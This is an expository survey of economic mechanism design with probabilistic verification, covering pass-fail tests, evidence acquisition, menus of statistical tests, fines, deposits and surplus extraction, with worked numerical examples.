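The principal may then do better with a test designed for a different type. If she mainly wants to stop type 0 from claiming to be type 1, she can give anyone who reports 1 the test for type 2. Type 0 passes that test only 5% as often as type 1 does, compared with 37% on type 1's own test. But an honest type 1 fails it almost two times in three, and a type 2 who reports 1 always passes. Neither test is best for every purpose, so one table can't represent her options.

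Sometimes a test checks something related to the agent's preferences but not the preferences themselves. A student card shows that a customer is a student, not what he would pay. Ball and Kattwinkel represent his type by two parts, a verifiable attribute a and a payoff type b, and let the pass probability depend only on the attributes:

α(a', b'|a, b) = α0(a'|a).

If α0 is most discerning, so is α. The test doesn't stop a student from understating his valuation, because students pass equally often whatever their valuations. But it can still be useful if students tend to have lower valuations than other customers, since the seller can offer students different terms.

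Finally, suppose every pass probability is 0 or 1 and everyone can pass as himself. The product on the right is 1 only if θ1 can pass as θ2 and θ2 can pass as θ3, and θ1 must then be able to pass as θ3. This is Green and Laffont's nested range condition, which the parking example violates.

### Why small lies must be risky

Suppose types vary on a continuous scale and a tiny lie carries a negligible risk of detection, even relative to its size. The product condition then implies that a large lie will also go undetected.

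To see why, divide the distance between types 0 and 1 into n equal steps. Applying the product condition repeatedly shows that the chance of passing off the whole lie is at least the chance of passing off all n small lies independently. If a lie of size h is caught with probability h², this is at least

(1 − 1/n²)ⁿ.

With 100 steps the bound is 0.99, and with 1,000 steps it is 0.999. Since the bound holds for every n, the large lie must succeed for certain. But if a lie of size h is caught with probability about λh, the bound is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as n grows, so a useful test is still possible.

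The local precision λ measures how fast the authentication rate falls as the true type moves away from the reported one. If λ is positive, the graph of α(θ'|θ) against the true type θ has a kink, or sharp peak, at θ'.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove a general version of the bound. They assume that α is most discerning, that honest agents always pass, and that for each report the pass probability is absolutely continuous in the true type, so it has no jumps and can be recovered by adding up its slopes. The slopes on either side of the truth must also exist and be integrable. Then, for any θ above θ',

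α(θ'|θ) ≥ exp(−∫ λ(s) ds), with s running from θ' to θ.

A matching bound holds for θ below θ', using the slopes on the other side.

A rate with no kink at the truth is therefore useless for verification. An honest agent passes with probability 1, the maximum, so a rate with no kink must be flat at the truth. The local precision is then zero for every type, and the bound becomes exp(0) = 1, so every type passes every test for certain.

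In their September 2019 draft, Ball and Kattwinkel suggest α(θ'|θ) = 1 − |θ' − θ|^σ, with σ greater than 1, as a pass rate with no kink. But this rate isn't most discerning. For example, with σ = 2 and types between 0 and 1, type 0 can pass as 1/2 and type 1/2 can pass as 1, each with probability 0.75, but type 0 can never pass as 1. The published paper omits this example.

The result doesn't apply to the theatre's checker or to deterministic tests, because their pass probabilities can jump. Smooth tests can still be useful in practice. The bell-shaped rate, for example, has no kink but separates distant types well. However, a principal with such tests must know her goal before she can assign one to each report. Ball and Kattwinkel use exp(−distance) in their pricing applications partly because it meets the bound exactly, which makes large lies as risky as the local precision allows.

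### Starting from the wrong table

Caragiannis and colleagues start directly from a table of pass probabilities and consider only mechanisms in which agents report truthfully. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) do the same in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, where they ask, among other things, how large fines must be for given chances of detection. Ball and Kattwinkel show that this approach loses nothing if the table is most discerning. If it isn't, the principal may do better by assigning the tests differently.

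Their February 2019 draft gives an example with three types, where τi is the test for anyone who reports θi.

| Type | Passes τ1 | Passes τ2 | Passes τ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| θ2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| θ3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The product condition fails because θ1 can pass as θ3 with probability only 1/8, which is less than 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Suppose the types are equally common and all want a good. The principal gains 1 from giving it to θ3, nothing from giving it to θ2, and loses 4 from giving it to θ1. If she always gives it to θ3, she must give it to θ2 at least half the time, or he will claim to be θ3. With the tests assigned as in the table, θ1 can then get the good with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 by claiming to be θ2, so she has to give it to him that often. She earns (1 − 4/6)/3 = 1/9 on average.

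She does better if she gives test τ3 to anyone who reports θ2 and gives the good to those who pass. An honest θ2 still gets the good half the time, but θ1 can now get it with probability only 1/8, whether he claims to be θ2 or θ3. Her average payoff rises by half, to (1 − 4/8)/3 = 1/6.

But τ3 doesn't work for θ2 in every problem. Ball and Kattwinkel also consider a principal who wants to give the good to θ2 for certain, to θ1 a third of the time, and never to θ3. She needs τ2, because θ2 fails τ3 half the time. If she also gave the good to agents who failed τ3, anyone could get it by claiming to be θ2.

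A modeller who must use the table could allow some agents to lie. In the example, the principal can earn the same 1/6 by giving the good only to people who report θ3 and pass τ3, and letting θ2 pose as θ3. But working out which lies to allow can be computationally hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even if there are only two outcomes and every type has the same preferences. The paper then looks only for the best truthful mechanism. In the earlier example with high- and low-quality goods, allowing lies isn't enough, because the principal has to choose between two tests by tossing a coin.

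## When the agent chooses the signal or gathers the evidence

So far, the principal has chosen the test, but in many settings the agent does. A lawyer decides which witness to call, and a job applicant decides whom to name as a referee. A division that wants money for a new product decides what market research to do and which results to pass on. Ben-Porath and colleagues (2026) ask when the principal can work out what to request from such an agent before she knows what she wants to achieve.

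In the signal-choice model, one of two models, the agent picks a random signal, and he and the principal see the result together. For example, a lawyer who calls a witness knows more than the judge about whether his client is guilty, so he can better guess what the witness will say, but he can't be sure. An applicant is in the same position when he chooses a referee.

In the evidence-acquisition model, the agent chooses how to search, and the search produces a random set of items. He sees the whole set and shows the principal one item. For example, the division might run several trials of a prototype and report only the best one. Limiting the agent to one item doesn't make the model less general, because a bundle of documents can count as one item.

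In both models the agent knows his type from the start, and his type determines which searches or signals he can use. The principal learns how the agent got his evidence only if the evidence itself shows it, as a certificate from a named exam does.

### Seven stages, and how to drop two

In the evidence-acquisition model, the principal may need a long protocol:

1. The agent reports his type.
2. The principal asks him to search in a particular way.
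3. He searches, in that way or another, and sees what he has found.
4. He reports what he has found.
5. The principal asks for one of the items he has reported.
6. He shows an item, which may be a different one.
7. The principal makes her decision.

The protocol is this long because the agent privately knows both his type and what he found, and he has two chances to disobey. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the principal may need every stage to get the best result and may have to randomize her requests.

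To shorten the protocol, they extend Bull and Watson's idea of normal evidence from types to search results. Evidence is now normal if every set M that a search might turn up contains an item m* with the following property:

if another possible set M' also contains m*, then M' contains everything in M.

Suppose the division's prototype reaches a speed of 80. The division can prove this speed or any lower one. Anyone who can prove 80 can also prove every lower speed, so proof of 80 is the maximal evidence.

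As in Bull and Watson's model, the principal can then always ask for the maximal evidence, because a liar who can show m* could also have shown any other item in M. This holds whatever the agent wants, so the principal can ask for the prototype's top speed even if the division would rather the prototype look slow.

The agent now knows which item the principal will want from each set, so they can skip stages 4 and 5, in which he reports what he found and she requests an item.

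The remaining problem is equivalent to the signal-choice model. The agent picks a way of searching and a plan for what to show, which together determine how likely the principal is to see each item. For example, "run ten trials and show the best" and "run ten trials and show the worst" are different signals. Without normality, treating the two choices as one could leave the principal worse off, because she would lose the chance to influence the agent after he has searched.

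Slightly modified versions of these results hold if the agent gathers his evidence before he meets the principal, as lawyers do before a trial.

### When proof of type is the wrong thing to request

A firm employs engineers and salespeople. Every engineer has an engineering certificate, and half of them also have a language certificate. Every salesperson has only a language certificate. Each employee can show one certificate and wants a posting abroad.

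The engineering certificate proves that its holder is an engineer. If the firm wants to send only engineers abroad, it has to ask for that certificate, because salespeople can show the other one.

Suppose instead that the firm wants to send abroad everyone who speaks the language, which means all the salespeople and half the engineers. It can send whoever shows a language certificate. Asking anyone who claims to hold both certificates for the engineering one wouldn't work. The firm would have to send abroad those who showed it, because otherwise engineers who speak the language would pose as salespeople. But then engineers who don't speak the language would claim to hold both certificates and go abroad too.

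So the right certificate to request from someone who holds both depends on the firm's goal. The engineering certificate proves his type but not what else he has. Ben-Porath and colleagues, whose own example has this structure, call evidence simplifiable if every set of evidence the agent might obtain contains one item that the principal can request whatever her goal. Normal evidence is simplifiable, but these certificates are not.

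Evidence can also be simplifiable without being normal. Suppose one type always has both a payslip and a bank statement. The other type has only one of them, a payslip with probability 0.3 or a statement with probability 0.7. Neither item is maximal evidence for the pair, but the principal can always ask the first type for the payslip, because the second type is less likely to have one. If the probabilities were reversed, she would ask for the statement, so she needs to know the probabilities to choose which item to request, which she doesn't with normal evidence.

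Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, study random evidence when several agents know the truth and the principal doesn't. They require every equilibrium to lead to the right decision, which the other models here don't. In their example, a government funds vaccine research. A medium-quality firm has a good candidate vaccine with probability 0.4, and a high-quality firm has one with probability 0.6. If the high-quality firm hides its good candidate one time in three, it shows one with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as a medium-quality firm. The government then can't guarantee that it will treat the two kinds of firm differently. It can guarantee this if the high-quality firm has even a 10% chance of finding something that a medium-quality firm never finds.

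Banerjee and Chen also let agents submit everything they have, because two different collections can contain the same most informative item. For example, if employees could show both certificates, the firm could tell which engineers spoke the language.

### Which signal to ask for

The principal still has to decide which signal to request from each type. Let S(θ) be the set of signals available to type θ, each of which is a probability distribution over messages. A conversion Λ replaces each message the principal sees with a lottery over messages, and sΛ is the distribution that results from applying Λ to signal s.

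Suppose s* and ŝ are both open to type θ. Ben-Porath and colleagues call s* more informative than ŝ if some conversion Λ satisfies two conditions:

- s*Λ = ŝ.
- For every type θ' and every signal s in S(θ'), type θ' could already have produced sΛ by choosing at random among the signals in S(θ').

The principal can then request s* instead of ŝ and convert the message, just as she can replace a test with a more θ-discerning one.

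In one example, an agent can produce a good or a bad report. Type θ1 has one signal and type θ2 has two.

| Signal | Good report | Good report after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| θ1's only signal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| θ2's first signal | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| θ2's second signal | 2/3 | 7/18 |

The conversion keeps a good report good with probability 1/6 and turns a bad report good with probability 5/6. It leaves θ1's signal unchanged and turns θ2's first signal into his second. If θ2 disobeys and uses his second signal, he gets a good report with probability 7/18. This lies between the 1/4 and 2/3 that his two signals give, so he could already have achieved it by mixing them. The first signal is therefore more informative. It is also further from θ1's signal, so it distinguishes the types better.

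However, the more informative signal isn't always the one that best separates the types. In another example, θ1's only signal always produces the message "yes". Type θ2 can choose a steady signal that always produces "no" or an erratic one that produces each answer half the time. The steady signal reveals his type for certain, so it seems the obvious one to request.

To replace the erratic signal with the steady one, the principal would have to keep each "yes", so that θ1's result doesn't change, and replace each "no" with a coin toss between "yes" and "no". But θ2 could then disobey and use the erratic signal. He would get "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, compared with at most 1/2 before.

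This matters for some goals. Suppose there are two decisions, a and b. Type θ1 prefers b and type θ2 prefers a. The principal wants to give a to θ1 and a fair lottery between a and b to θ2. She can do this by choosing a after "yes" and b after "no", because θ2 will then choose the erratic signal. If she asks θ2 for the steady signal instead, she has to respond to "no" with the fair lottery. She must still choose a after every "yes", or θ1 would change his report to get a chance of b. Type θ2 would then use the erratic signal and get a with probability 3/4.

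Sometimes each type has a signal that is more informative than all his others. Suppose an applicant's ability is a number, and he can find a referee to give him any random score that is never negative and averages no more than his ability. An applicant of ability 5 could name someone who will certainly say 5, or someone equally likely to say 0 or 10. The principal can always ask for the first referee, and she can reproduce the second by replacing a score of 5 with a coin toss between 0 and 10. This doesn't change anyone's average score, so a weaker applicant still can't get an average above his ability.

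She can then treat the reference as a test that an applicant passes only if his referee gives exactly the score he claimed. An applicant of ability 3 who claims to be a 5 has at most a 60% chance of passing, since his average score would otherwise exceed 3. In general, the authentication rate is θ/θ' for anyone who exaggerates his ability from θ to θ', and 1 for anyone who understates it.

### The link to pass-fail tests

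Ball and Kattwinkel's model fits this framework if the message names the test as well as the result. The agent has two signals for each test, one in which he tries and one in which he fails for certain. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that trying on test τ is a more informative signal for type θ than trying on test ψ exactly when τ is more θ-discerning than ψ.

The conditions on k1 and k0 follow from the general definition. The inequality for liars holds because another type θ' who tries on τ must not pass more often after the conversion than he could on ψ. If θ fails τ on purpose, he gets a converted pass with probability k0. He must already have been able to pass ψ with at least that probability, so k0 can't exceed π(ψ|θ). Since π(ψ|θ) is a weighted average of k1 and k0, k1 must be at least k0.

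Ben-Porath and colleagues' model covers more situations than Ball and Kattwinkel's. The agent can conceal which signal he chose and may have to search for his evidence, and the messages need no ranking. To compare two signals, though, a modeller must find one conversion that works for every signal of every type, which is usually harder than comparing pass rates. Ben-Porath and colleagues also give no general converse like the one Ball and Kattwinkel prove for pass-fail tests and, unlike Ball and Kattwinkel, don't apply their results to pricing.

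Zou (2026), in *Brave New Data*, uses the probabilistic verification approach to study how a buyer should pay an expert to search for evidence. The expert has a private opinion about which of two states is true. He chooses which state to look for evidence of and how hard to look. He can hide proof but can't forge it. It is optimal for the buyer to pay only for proof, at rates that don't depend on the expert's opinion.

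If searching takes little effort, the best contract pays the same for proof of either state. The expert then looks for proof of the state he thinks more likely, because that gives him a better chance of being paid. The buyer can still learn from a thorough search that finds nothing. Suppose the expert thinks state 1 has an 80% chance of being true, and his search would find proof of it with probability q if it were true. If he finds nothing, state 2 is more likely than state 1 when q exceeds 0.75.

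As searching becomes more expensive, the buyer does better by paying for proof of only one state, even though both states matter equally to him. Some experts then look for proof that would overturn their opinion. Zou assumes that payments can't be negative or random and that the buyer considers every opinion equally likely.

### Asking several agents in turn

When several agents compete for one good, each may decide that gathering evidence isn't worthwhile. *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2023, revised August 2026) studies a university with one new post that every department wants. A department has to spend c to learn and prove how valuable it would be to the university to give it the post. The post is worth 1 to the department that gets it, and there are no payments.

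If N identical departments all provide evidence and the best one wins, each has a 1/N chance. They will agree to this only if c is at most 1/N. If c is higher, the university does best to approach them one at a time in a random order, without telling them their place in it. It gives the post to the first department whose proven value exceeds a threshold v̂. If none does, it gives the post to the best of them. The threshold satisfies

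1/c = 1 + F(v̂) + F(v̂)² + … + F(v̂)^(N−1),

where F(v̂) is the probability that a department's value is below v̂.

Suppose two departments have c = 0.6 and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They won't both provide evidence in an open contest, since each would win with probability only 0.5. The formula gives a threshold of 2/3. A department that knew it was first would win with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 4/9, or about 0.56, and would refuse. One that knew it was second would win with probability 2/3. A department that the university approaches without revealing its place wins with probability 0.6, which equals c, so it is just willing to provide evidence.

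The post then produces an average value of about 0.66. Assigning it without evidence would produce 0.5, and comparing both departments every time would produce 0.67.

Adding a third identical department lowers the threshold to about 0.46, because each department now has more rivals and needs more encouragement. The university still asks 1/c departments on average (about 1.67), but it can ask all three when the first two have low values. The average value rises to about 0.69.

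If the departments differ, the university adds a bonus λ to the proven value of any department that is hard to motivate. The problem then resembles one that Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, in which someone pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and can keep only one. Each department is a box whose prize is its value plus its bonus, and whose opening cost is λ times c. The university divides the departments into tiers. It approaches the departments within a tier in random order before moving to the next tier, and it lowers the threshold as it goes. A department with a lower cost and better prospects is never in a later tier than a weaker one. Similar departments share a tier, so the university still has to hide their places in the order.

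Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that the departments know nothing about their own value at first, so there is no type to report. They also assume that the university keeps its word and can hide the order, though they acknowledge that departments might guess their place in it from how long the process has run. They find no general rule for how the best mechanism changes with costs when departments differ.

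### Menus of statistical tests

A principal who can charge fees can also let agents choose how strict a test to take. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies a regulator who approves drugs based on trials. A firm doesn't know whether its drug works, but its type is its private estimate q of the probability that the drug doesn't work.

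The regulator approves a drug if the trial's p-value is below a threshold τ. An ineffective drug passes with probability τ and an effective one with a higher probability β(τ), the test's power. The regulator wants at most a quarter of approved drugs to be ineffective. She can therefore use a more lenient test for firms with good prospects, but every firm would like to claim good prospects.

Suppose she has two tests:

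| Drug or firm | Passes strict test | Passes lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective drug | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Effective drug | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Optimistic firm (q = 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Pessimistic firm (q = 0.7) | 0.056 | 0.288 |

If optimists take the lenient test and pessimists the strict one, exactly a quarter of the approved drugs from each group are ineffective. If everyone takes the lenient test, 44% of the pessimists' approved drugs are ineffective. If everyone takes the strict test, the regulator approves only 14% of the optimists' effective drugs instead of 54%.

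Suppose approval is worth 100 to a firm, and the regulator charges 5 for the strict test and 30 for the lenient one. An optimist expects to gain 36 − 30 = 6 from the lenient test and 8 − 5 = 3 from the strict one. A pessimist expects to lose 1.2 on the lenient test and gain 0.6 on the strict one. Each firm therefore picks the test the regulator would have given it if she had known its type.

Shi and colleagues describe every menu that separates firms in this way. A contract for firms that report p consists of a threshold τ(p), a reward R(p) for approval and a fee C(p). A firm of type q that chooses it expects

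R(p)[qτ(p) + (1 − q)β(τ(p))] − C(p).

A firm's expected payoff from each contract, plotted against q, is a downward-sloping straight line, and each firm chooses the contract whose line is highest at its own q. The regulator can take any strictly convex, decreasing curve G that never falls below zero and set the reward and fee so that the line for type p's contract is the tangent to G at p. Since a strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch, each firm does best with its own contract and earns G(q). Conversely, every separating menu comes from some curve of this kind.

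The thresholds don't depend on which curve the regulator picks, so she can always match the accuracy of someone who knew every firm's type. If she picks an almost straight curve that lies just above the line of the contract meant for the least promising type, this costs her almost no more than offering that contract to every firm. Promising firms still earn an information rent, but they would have earned nearly as much under the single contract.

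This assumes that the regulator controls the rewards as well as the fees. If the market fixes the reward, she can separate firms only over a range of thresholds where loosening the test helps effective drugs more than ineffective ones. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, this rules out thresholds above 0.31, so she can't separate firms that believe their drug has more than a 57% chance of working. Wittbrodt and Yoder (2025), in *Delegating Experiments*, consider a regulator who can't use payments and can only restrict which trials firms run.

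The regulator must also know the power of her tests. In simulations with a fixed reward, Shi and colleagues find that the share of ineffective drugs barely exceeds its limit if effective drugs work better than she assumed, but can far exceed it if they work less well. They recommend designing the menu for the weakest plausible effect. Their model also reduces everything a firm knows to a single probability and assumes that firms can't tamper with the trial.

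## How large punishments make weak tests strong

In most of the examples so far, an agent who fails a test loses only what he was asking for. If the principal can take more from him, she can deter lying with a test that rarely catches a liar. Caragiannis and colleagues show that if there is no limit on what a liar can lose, a very weak test can be enough to achieve any goal.

### Losing the payment but keeping the outcome

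In one model, the agent reports a type, and the principal carries out her decision for that type before checking the report. If she catches a lie, the agent keeps the outcome but does not get his payment, and he may also have to pay a fine.

Suppose a machine needs 10 hours for a scheduled job, but its owner says 12. An inspector wants to visit when the job is due to finish, but he has other duties and is equally likely to arrive at any time within four hours of that time, from hour 8 to hour 16. He has a one in four chance of arriving between hours 10 and 12, when he would find the machine idle and catch the owner. A bigger exaggeration can raise the chance of detection, but never above one half.

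Let u(x, θ) now stand for what outcome x is worth to type θ before any money changes hands. The principal pays p(θ') to anyone who reports θ', and F(θ'|θ) is the fine if she catches type θ making that report. Honest agents always pass. Type θ tells the truth if, for every θ',

u(f(θ), θ) + p(θ) ≥ u(f(θ'), θ) + α(θ'|θ)p(θ') − (1 − α(θ'|θ))F(θ'|θ).

If b is what he would gain from the lie if nobody checked, this becomes

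b ≤ (1 − α(θ'|θ)) [p(θ') + F(θ'|θ)].

The square bracket contains everything he loses if the principal catches him. If she catches 1% of such lies, he must stand to lose at least 100b to be deterred. For a lie worth $50, that is $5,000. If she caught 10% of them, $500 would be enough.

The principal chooses the payments, but the fines are set outside the mechanism and go to a third party. The model is therefore better suited to a principal who pays agents than to one who sells to them. The payment p(θ') to a buyer is negative, so if the seller catches him lying and there is no fine, he keeps the good and pays nothing.

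### When every social choice function is within reach

Suppose a charity wants to give a computer to poor households but not to rich ones. A poor household values the computer at $400 and a rich one at $1,000. Without a check, rich households would claim to be poor unless the charity paid them at least $1,000 more than poor ones. But if it paid them over $400 more, poor households would claim to be rich.

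Caragiannis and colleagues build on a 1987 result by Jean-Charles Rochet, which represents such conflicts as a graph. An arrow runs from each type to every other type, and its weight is what the first type would lose by swapping his outcome for the other's, before payments. The arrow from poor to rich has weight 400 and the arrow back has weight −1,000. Without a check, truth-telling requires

p(θ') − p(θ) ≤ the weight of the arrow from θ to θ'.

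The payments on the left cancel around any loop of arrows, so the weights must add up to at least zero. Here they add up to −600, so no payments can work. Rochet proved that suitable payments exist whenever no loop has a negative total.

When the principal can check reports, Caragiannis and colleagues delete the arrow for every lie she has some chance of catching. She can truthfully implement a social choice function exactly when no loop among the remaining arrows has a negative total. To prove that this condition is enough, they start with payments that satisfy the remaining arrows, then add the same large amount to every payment. The addition cancels out for lies that are never caught, so those constraints still hold. But anyone who tells a lie that might be caught now risks losing the extra amount, which can be large enough for that risk to outweigh any gain.

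If every lie is risky, no arrows remain, and the principal can implement every social choice function. For example, if the charity catches 1% of lies in either direction, it can pay poor households $29,648 and rich ones $30,352. With a 20% chance of detection, payments of $1,111 and $1,889 would be enough.

The charity only needs to be able to catch one of the two lies, because deleting one arrow breaks the loop. If it caught 1% of rich households that claimed to be poor, but no poor households that claimed to be rich, payments of $60,000 and $60,400 would work.

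The theorem assumes that the values of outcomes are bounded and that all nonzero detection probabilities exceed some positive minimum. The second assumption holds automatically when there are finitely many types, but it can fail when types are continuous. Suppose the charity wants to give computers to everyone who values them below some cutoff. Adding the constraints for two households just either side of the cutoff shows that their payments must total at least the difference in their values divided by the chance of detection. If a lie of size h is caught with probability h², this total is at least 1/h, which grows without limit as the households get closer. Payments that large would tempt everyone else to lie. If the probability is λh instead, the total need only be 1/λ. As in the earlier discussion of local precision, the chance of catching a small lie must be large enough relative to the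 size of the lie.

### Asking for a deposit

A charity that could afford to pay every household $30,000 could also afford to give them all computers. But it can create the same incentives with a deposit. It could collect $30,000 from every household before asking for a report, then make the payments above to those it doesn't catch lying. The deposit lowers the payoffs from honesty and lying equally, so honesty is still best. Poor households end up paying $352 for a computer worth $400 to them, and rich households receive $352. If the two groups are equally common, the charity pays only for the computers.

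The deposit works because honest households always pass the test and get their money back. A seller could use the same method to charge each buyer his full valuation. If there were finitely many possible valuations and every lie had some chance of failing the test, she could set the deposit high enough to deter all lies and leave buyers no information rent.

Large punishments are impossible if the agent has the right to walk away without paying after the test, because an agent who failed would take back his deposit. Ball and Kattwinkel give buyers this right in their pricing problems, so the quality of the test matters much more. As the test improves, their solution moves continuously from the best mechanism without verification to full extraction of the surplus.

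### Finding the cheapest payments

If the principal can't take deposits or collect fines, she will want to keep payments low without driving honest agents away. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, among truthful mechanisms, a single payment schedule pays every type no more than any other workable schedule does.

If two schedules work, then paying each type the smaller of his two amounts also works. Suppose type θ's smaller amount comes from the first schedule. He didn't want to lie under that schedule, and the new one pays no more for any lie, so he still tells the truth. He also still wants to take part. The principal can keep lowering payments in this way until she reaches the minimum. She doesn't need to know how common each type is, and the same schedule minimizes both her average payment and her largest one.

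A computer can find this schedule quickly. With n types, the schedule must satisfy n² linear constraints, each involving at most two payments. An existing algorithm solves such problems in time proportional to n⁴ log n.

If the principal lets agents lie, as in the parking example, the problem can remain NP-hard even when she has already chosen an outcome for each report and only has to set the payments. Caragiannis and colleagues find a fast method for one special case, in which the types form a line, each agent can pass only as his own type or the next one, and every outcome is a task he would rather not do.

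### Betting on a later signal

The principal may not need a test if she will later see something related to the agent's type. In *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988), a buyer doesn't know a seller's costs, but both later see a signal correlated with them.

Suppose a government wants a road that costs an efficient firm $100 million to build and an inefficient one $120 million. If the government pays whatever cost a firm reports, the efficient firm will claim $120 million and keep the extra $20 million. But after the contract is signed, a wage index comes out that is high with probability 0.6 if the firm is inefficient and 0.5 if the firm is efficient.

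The government can offer $200 million to any firm that reports high costs, paid only if the index is high. An inefficient firm receives 0.6 × $200 million = $120 million on average, which covers its costs. An efficient firm that lies receives 0.5 × $200 million = $100 million on average, so it gains nothing. The government gets its road from either firm at cost.

If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50, the government could pay the firm 1,100 after a high index and demand 900 from it after a low one. The averages would again be 120 and 100. A signal barely related to costs therefore works as well as a good one, provided the firm cares only about averages and can pay the 900.

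Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, apply the same idea to auctions where bidders know something about each other that the seller doesn't. Bidders for an oil field, for example, may have similar estimates of its value, so each bidder's report is evidence about the others' estimates. The seller can add a bet on the rivals' reports to each bidder's price.

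To extract the full surplus whatever the agents' preferences, the seller needs a bet for each type that breaks even on average for that type and loses on average for every other type. She can then raise the stakes until no lie is worthwhile. Such a bet exists exactly when the type's list of signal probabilities isn't a weighted average of the other types' lists. If it were, the other types' expected winnings would have a weighted average of zero, so at least one of them would not lose on average by taking the bet.

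Now suppose there are three firms, with costs of 100, 110 and 130, and the index is high with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The middle firm's probability is the average of the other two, so any bet that is fair to it will favour one of its neighbours or make no difference to either. The government can still deter both neighbours from claiming to be the middle firm. Let R be how much more it pays the middle firm when the index is high than when it is low. By claiming to be the middle firm, the cheapest firm gains 10 on the basic price and loses 0.3R on the bet on average, while the most expensive firm loses 20 on the price and gains 0.3R. Neither gains by lying if R is between about 33 and 67.

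If the middle firm's cost were 120, the government would need R to be at least 67 to deter the lowest-cost firm and at most 33 to deter the highest-cost firm. Raising the stakes wouldn't help, because it would make lying more attractive to one of them. This problem doesn't arise in Caragiannis and colleagues' model, where an honest agent always passes the test, so no liar can do better on it.

Riordan and Sappington give two conditions, either of which lets the buyer do as well as if she knew the seller's costs. One is that there are at least as many signals as types and the types' probability lists are linearly independent. The other is that one signal becomes more likely as costs rise, and its probability is more concave in the type than the cost function is. The first three-firm example meets this condition, and the second doesn't.

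Economists have disagreed about how often full extraction is possible. In models with a fixed, finite number of types, it is possible for almost all probability distributions. But *On the Generic (Im)possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that this result depends on which distributions the model allows. If the allowed distributions include every mixture of one another, and at least one satisfies a further condition that prevents extraction, then full extraction is typically impossible. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) consider a designer who knows only a range of possible beliefs for each type, and find that full extraction is neither typically possible nor typically impossible.

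### When the agent can't lose that much

Limited liability caps how much the agent can lose. In the road example with two firms, suppose no firm can lose more than $60 million. The government must pay a firm that reports high costs at least 60 when the index is low, so it needs to pay only 160 when the index is high. On average, an inefficient firm still gets 120, but an efficient one that lies gets 110. To keep the efficient firm honest, the government has to leave it a profit of 10, half of what it would keep without the index.

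Once the stakes are limited, the accuracy of the signal matters again. With the weaker signal, the same cap would leave the efficient firm 18.8 of its original profit of 20.

The government could also order less work from firms that report high costs, which makes the lie less profitable. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, calculate how much a firm must be able to lose before the government can avoid cutting work in this way. They find that when there are more than two signals, it can help to use three levels of profit rather than a single reward and a single punishment, because the extra level makes it easier to deter lying by firms on both sides of the middle type.

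Risk aversion has a similar effect. The honest inefficient firm in the first road contract receives either 200 or nothing, and a cautious firm would want more than 120 on average to accept that. With the weaker signal, the gap between its payments is ten times as large and their variance about a hundred times as large. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) credits an earlier paper by Jacques Robert with showing that either limited liability or risk aversion is enough to make full extraction fail. Risk aversion matters less when honest agents always get their deposit back, because they bear no risk.

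### Penalties that make honesty obvious

Even if honesty is an agent's best choice, he may not realise it. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, whenever an agent has to act, the worst that can happen to him if he is honest is at least as good as the best that can happen if he lies. He doesn't have to predict what others will do. Shengwu Li introduced the idea in 2017, partly to explain why people find it easier to bid well in an auction with a rising price than in an equivalent sealed-bid auction.

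*Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* shows that fines can make honesty the obvious choice for any social choice function if the principal can check everyone. The agent averages over his chance of being caught but assumes the worst about other people. If the best and worst outcomes differ in value to him by at most $100, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must therefore be at least $100.

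With 1,000 people and a fine of $10,000, the principal can check each person with probability 1%, or about ten people in total. To check only ten people out of a million, she would need a fine of $10 million. To keep the number of checks constant, she has to raise the fine in proportion to the number of people. Ferraioli and Ventre themselves doubt that anyone could enforce such fines. More reliable checks allow lower fines, but if the chances of detection stay the same, the fines can't be much lower.

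Large fines don't help with people the principal can't check. Ferraioli and Ventre consider a town that wants to build a bridge if at least c of its n residents value it highly, with no payments apart from fines. A resident who wants the bridge might say so and still not get it because too few others say the same. If he denied wanting it, he might get it anyway because enough others say they want it. Honesty is therefore not obviously best for him until the result is nearly settled.

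For some choices of c, the town may have to subject almost every resident to checks. With 10,001 residents and a threshold of 101, an obviously strategyproof mechanism must in some cases cover more than 9,800 of them on average. Knowing how common each type is doesn't remove the problem, nor does allowing the mechanism to make mistakes that become negligible as the town grows.

### Punishing people who told the truth

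The main objection to extreme penalties is that honest people sometimes fail tests. Suppose a false benefit claim is worth $50, and the check rejects 2% of false claims and 1% of true ones. To deter lying, the office must put $5,000 at stake, because a liar is only one percentage point more likely to fail. If this deters all lying, everyone who loses the $5,000 is honest.

The usual reply is that the office can compensate claimants in advance. If it adds $50 to every claim, honest people lose nothing on average, just as the inefficient firm broke even on its bet. But one honest person in a hundred still loses $5,000, and the extra $50 may not persuade a cautious person to claim. The office, like the employer in the hiring example, would also have to punish people it knew to be honest.

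*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies students who report their own marks on a home exam. Marks run from 0 to 1, and a teacher can retest a few students under supervision. If the retest always reveals a student's true mark, she can retest 1% of the class and give −200 to anyone whose report was wrong, and nobody would gain by lying. But if results vary from day to day, an honest student who does worse on the retest also gets −200. Even a perfect retest would also punish students who made an honest mistake in their report or didn't understand why they should tell the truth.

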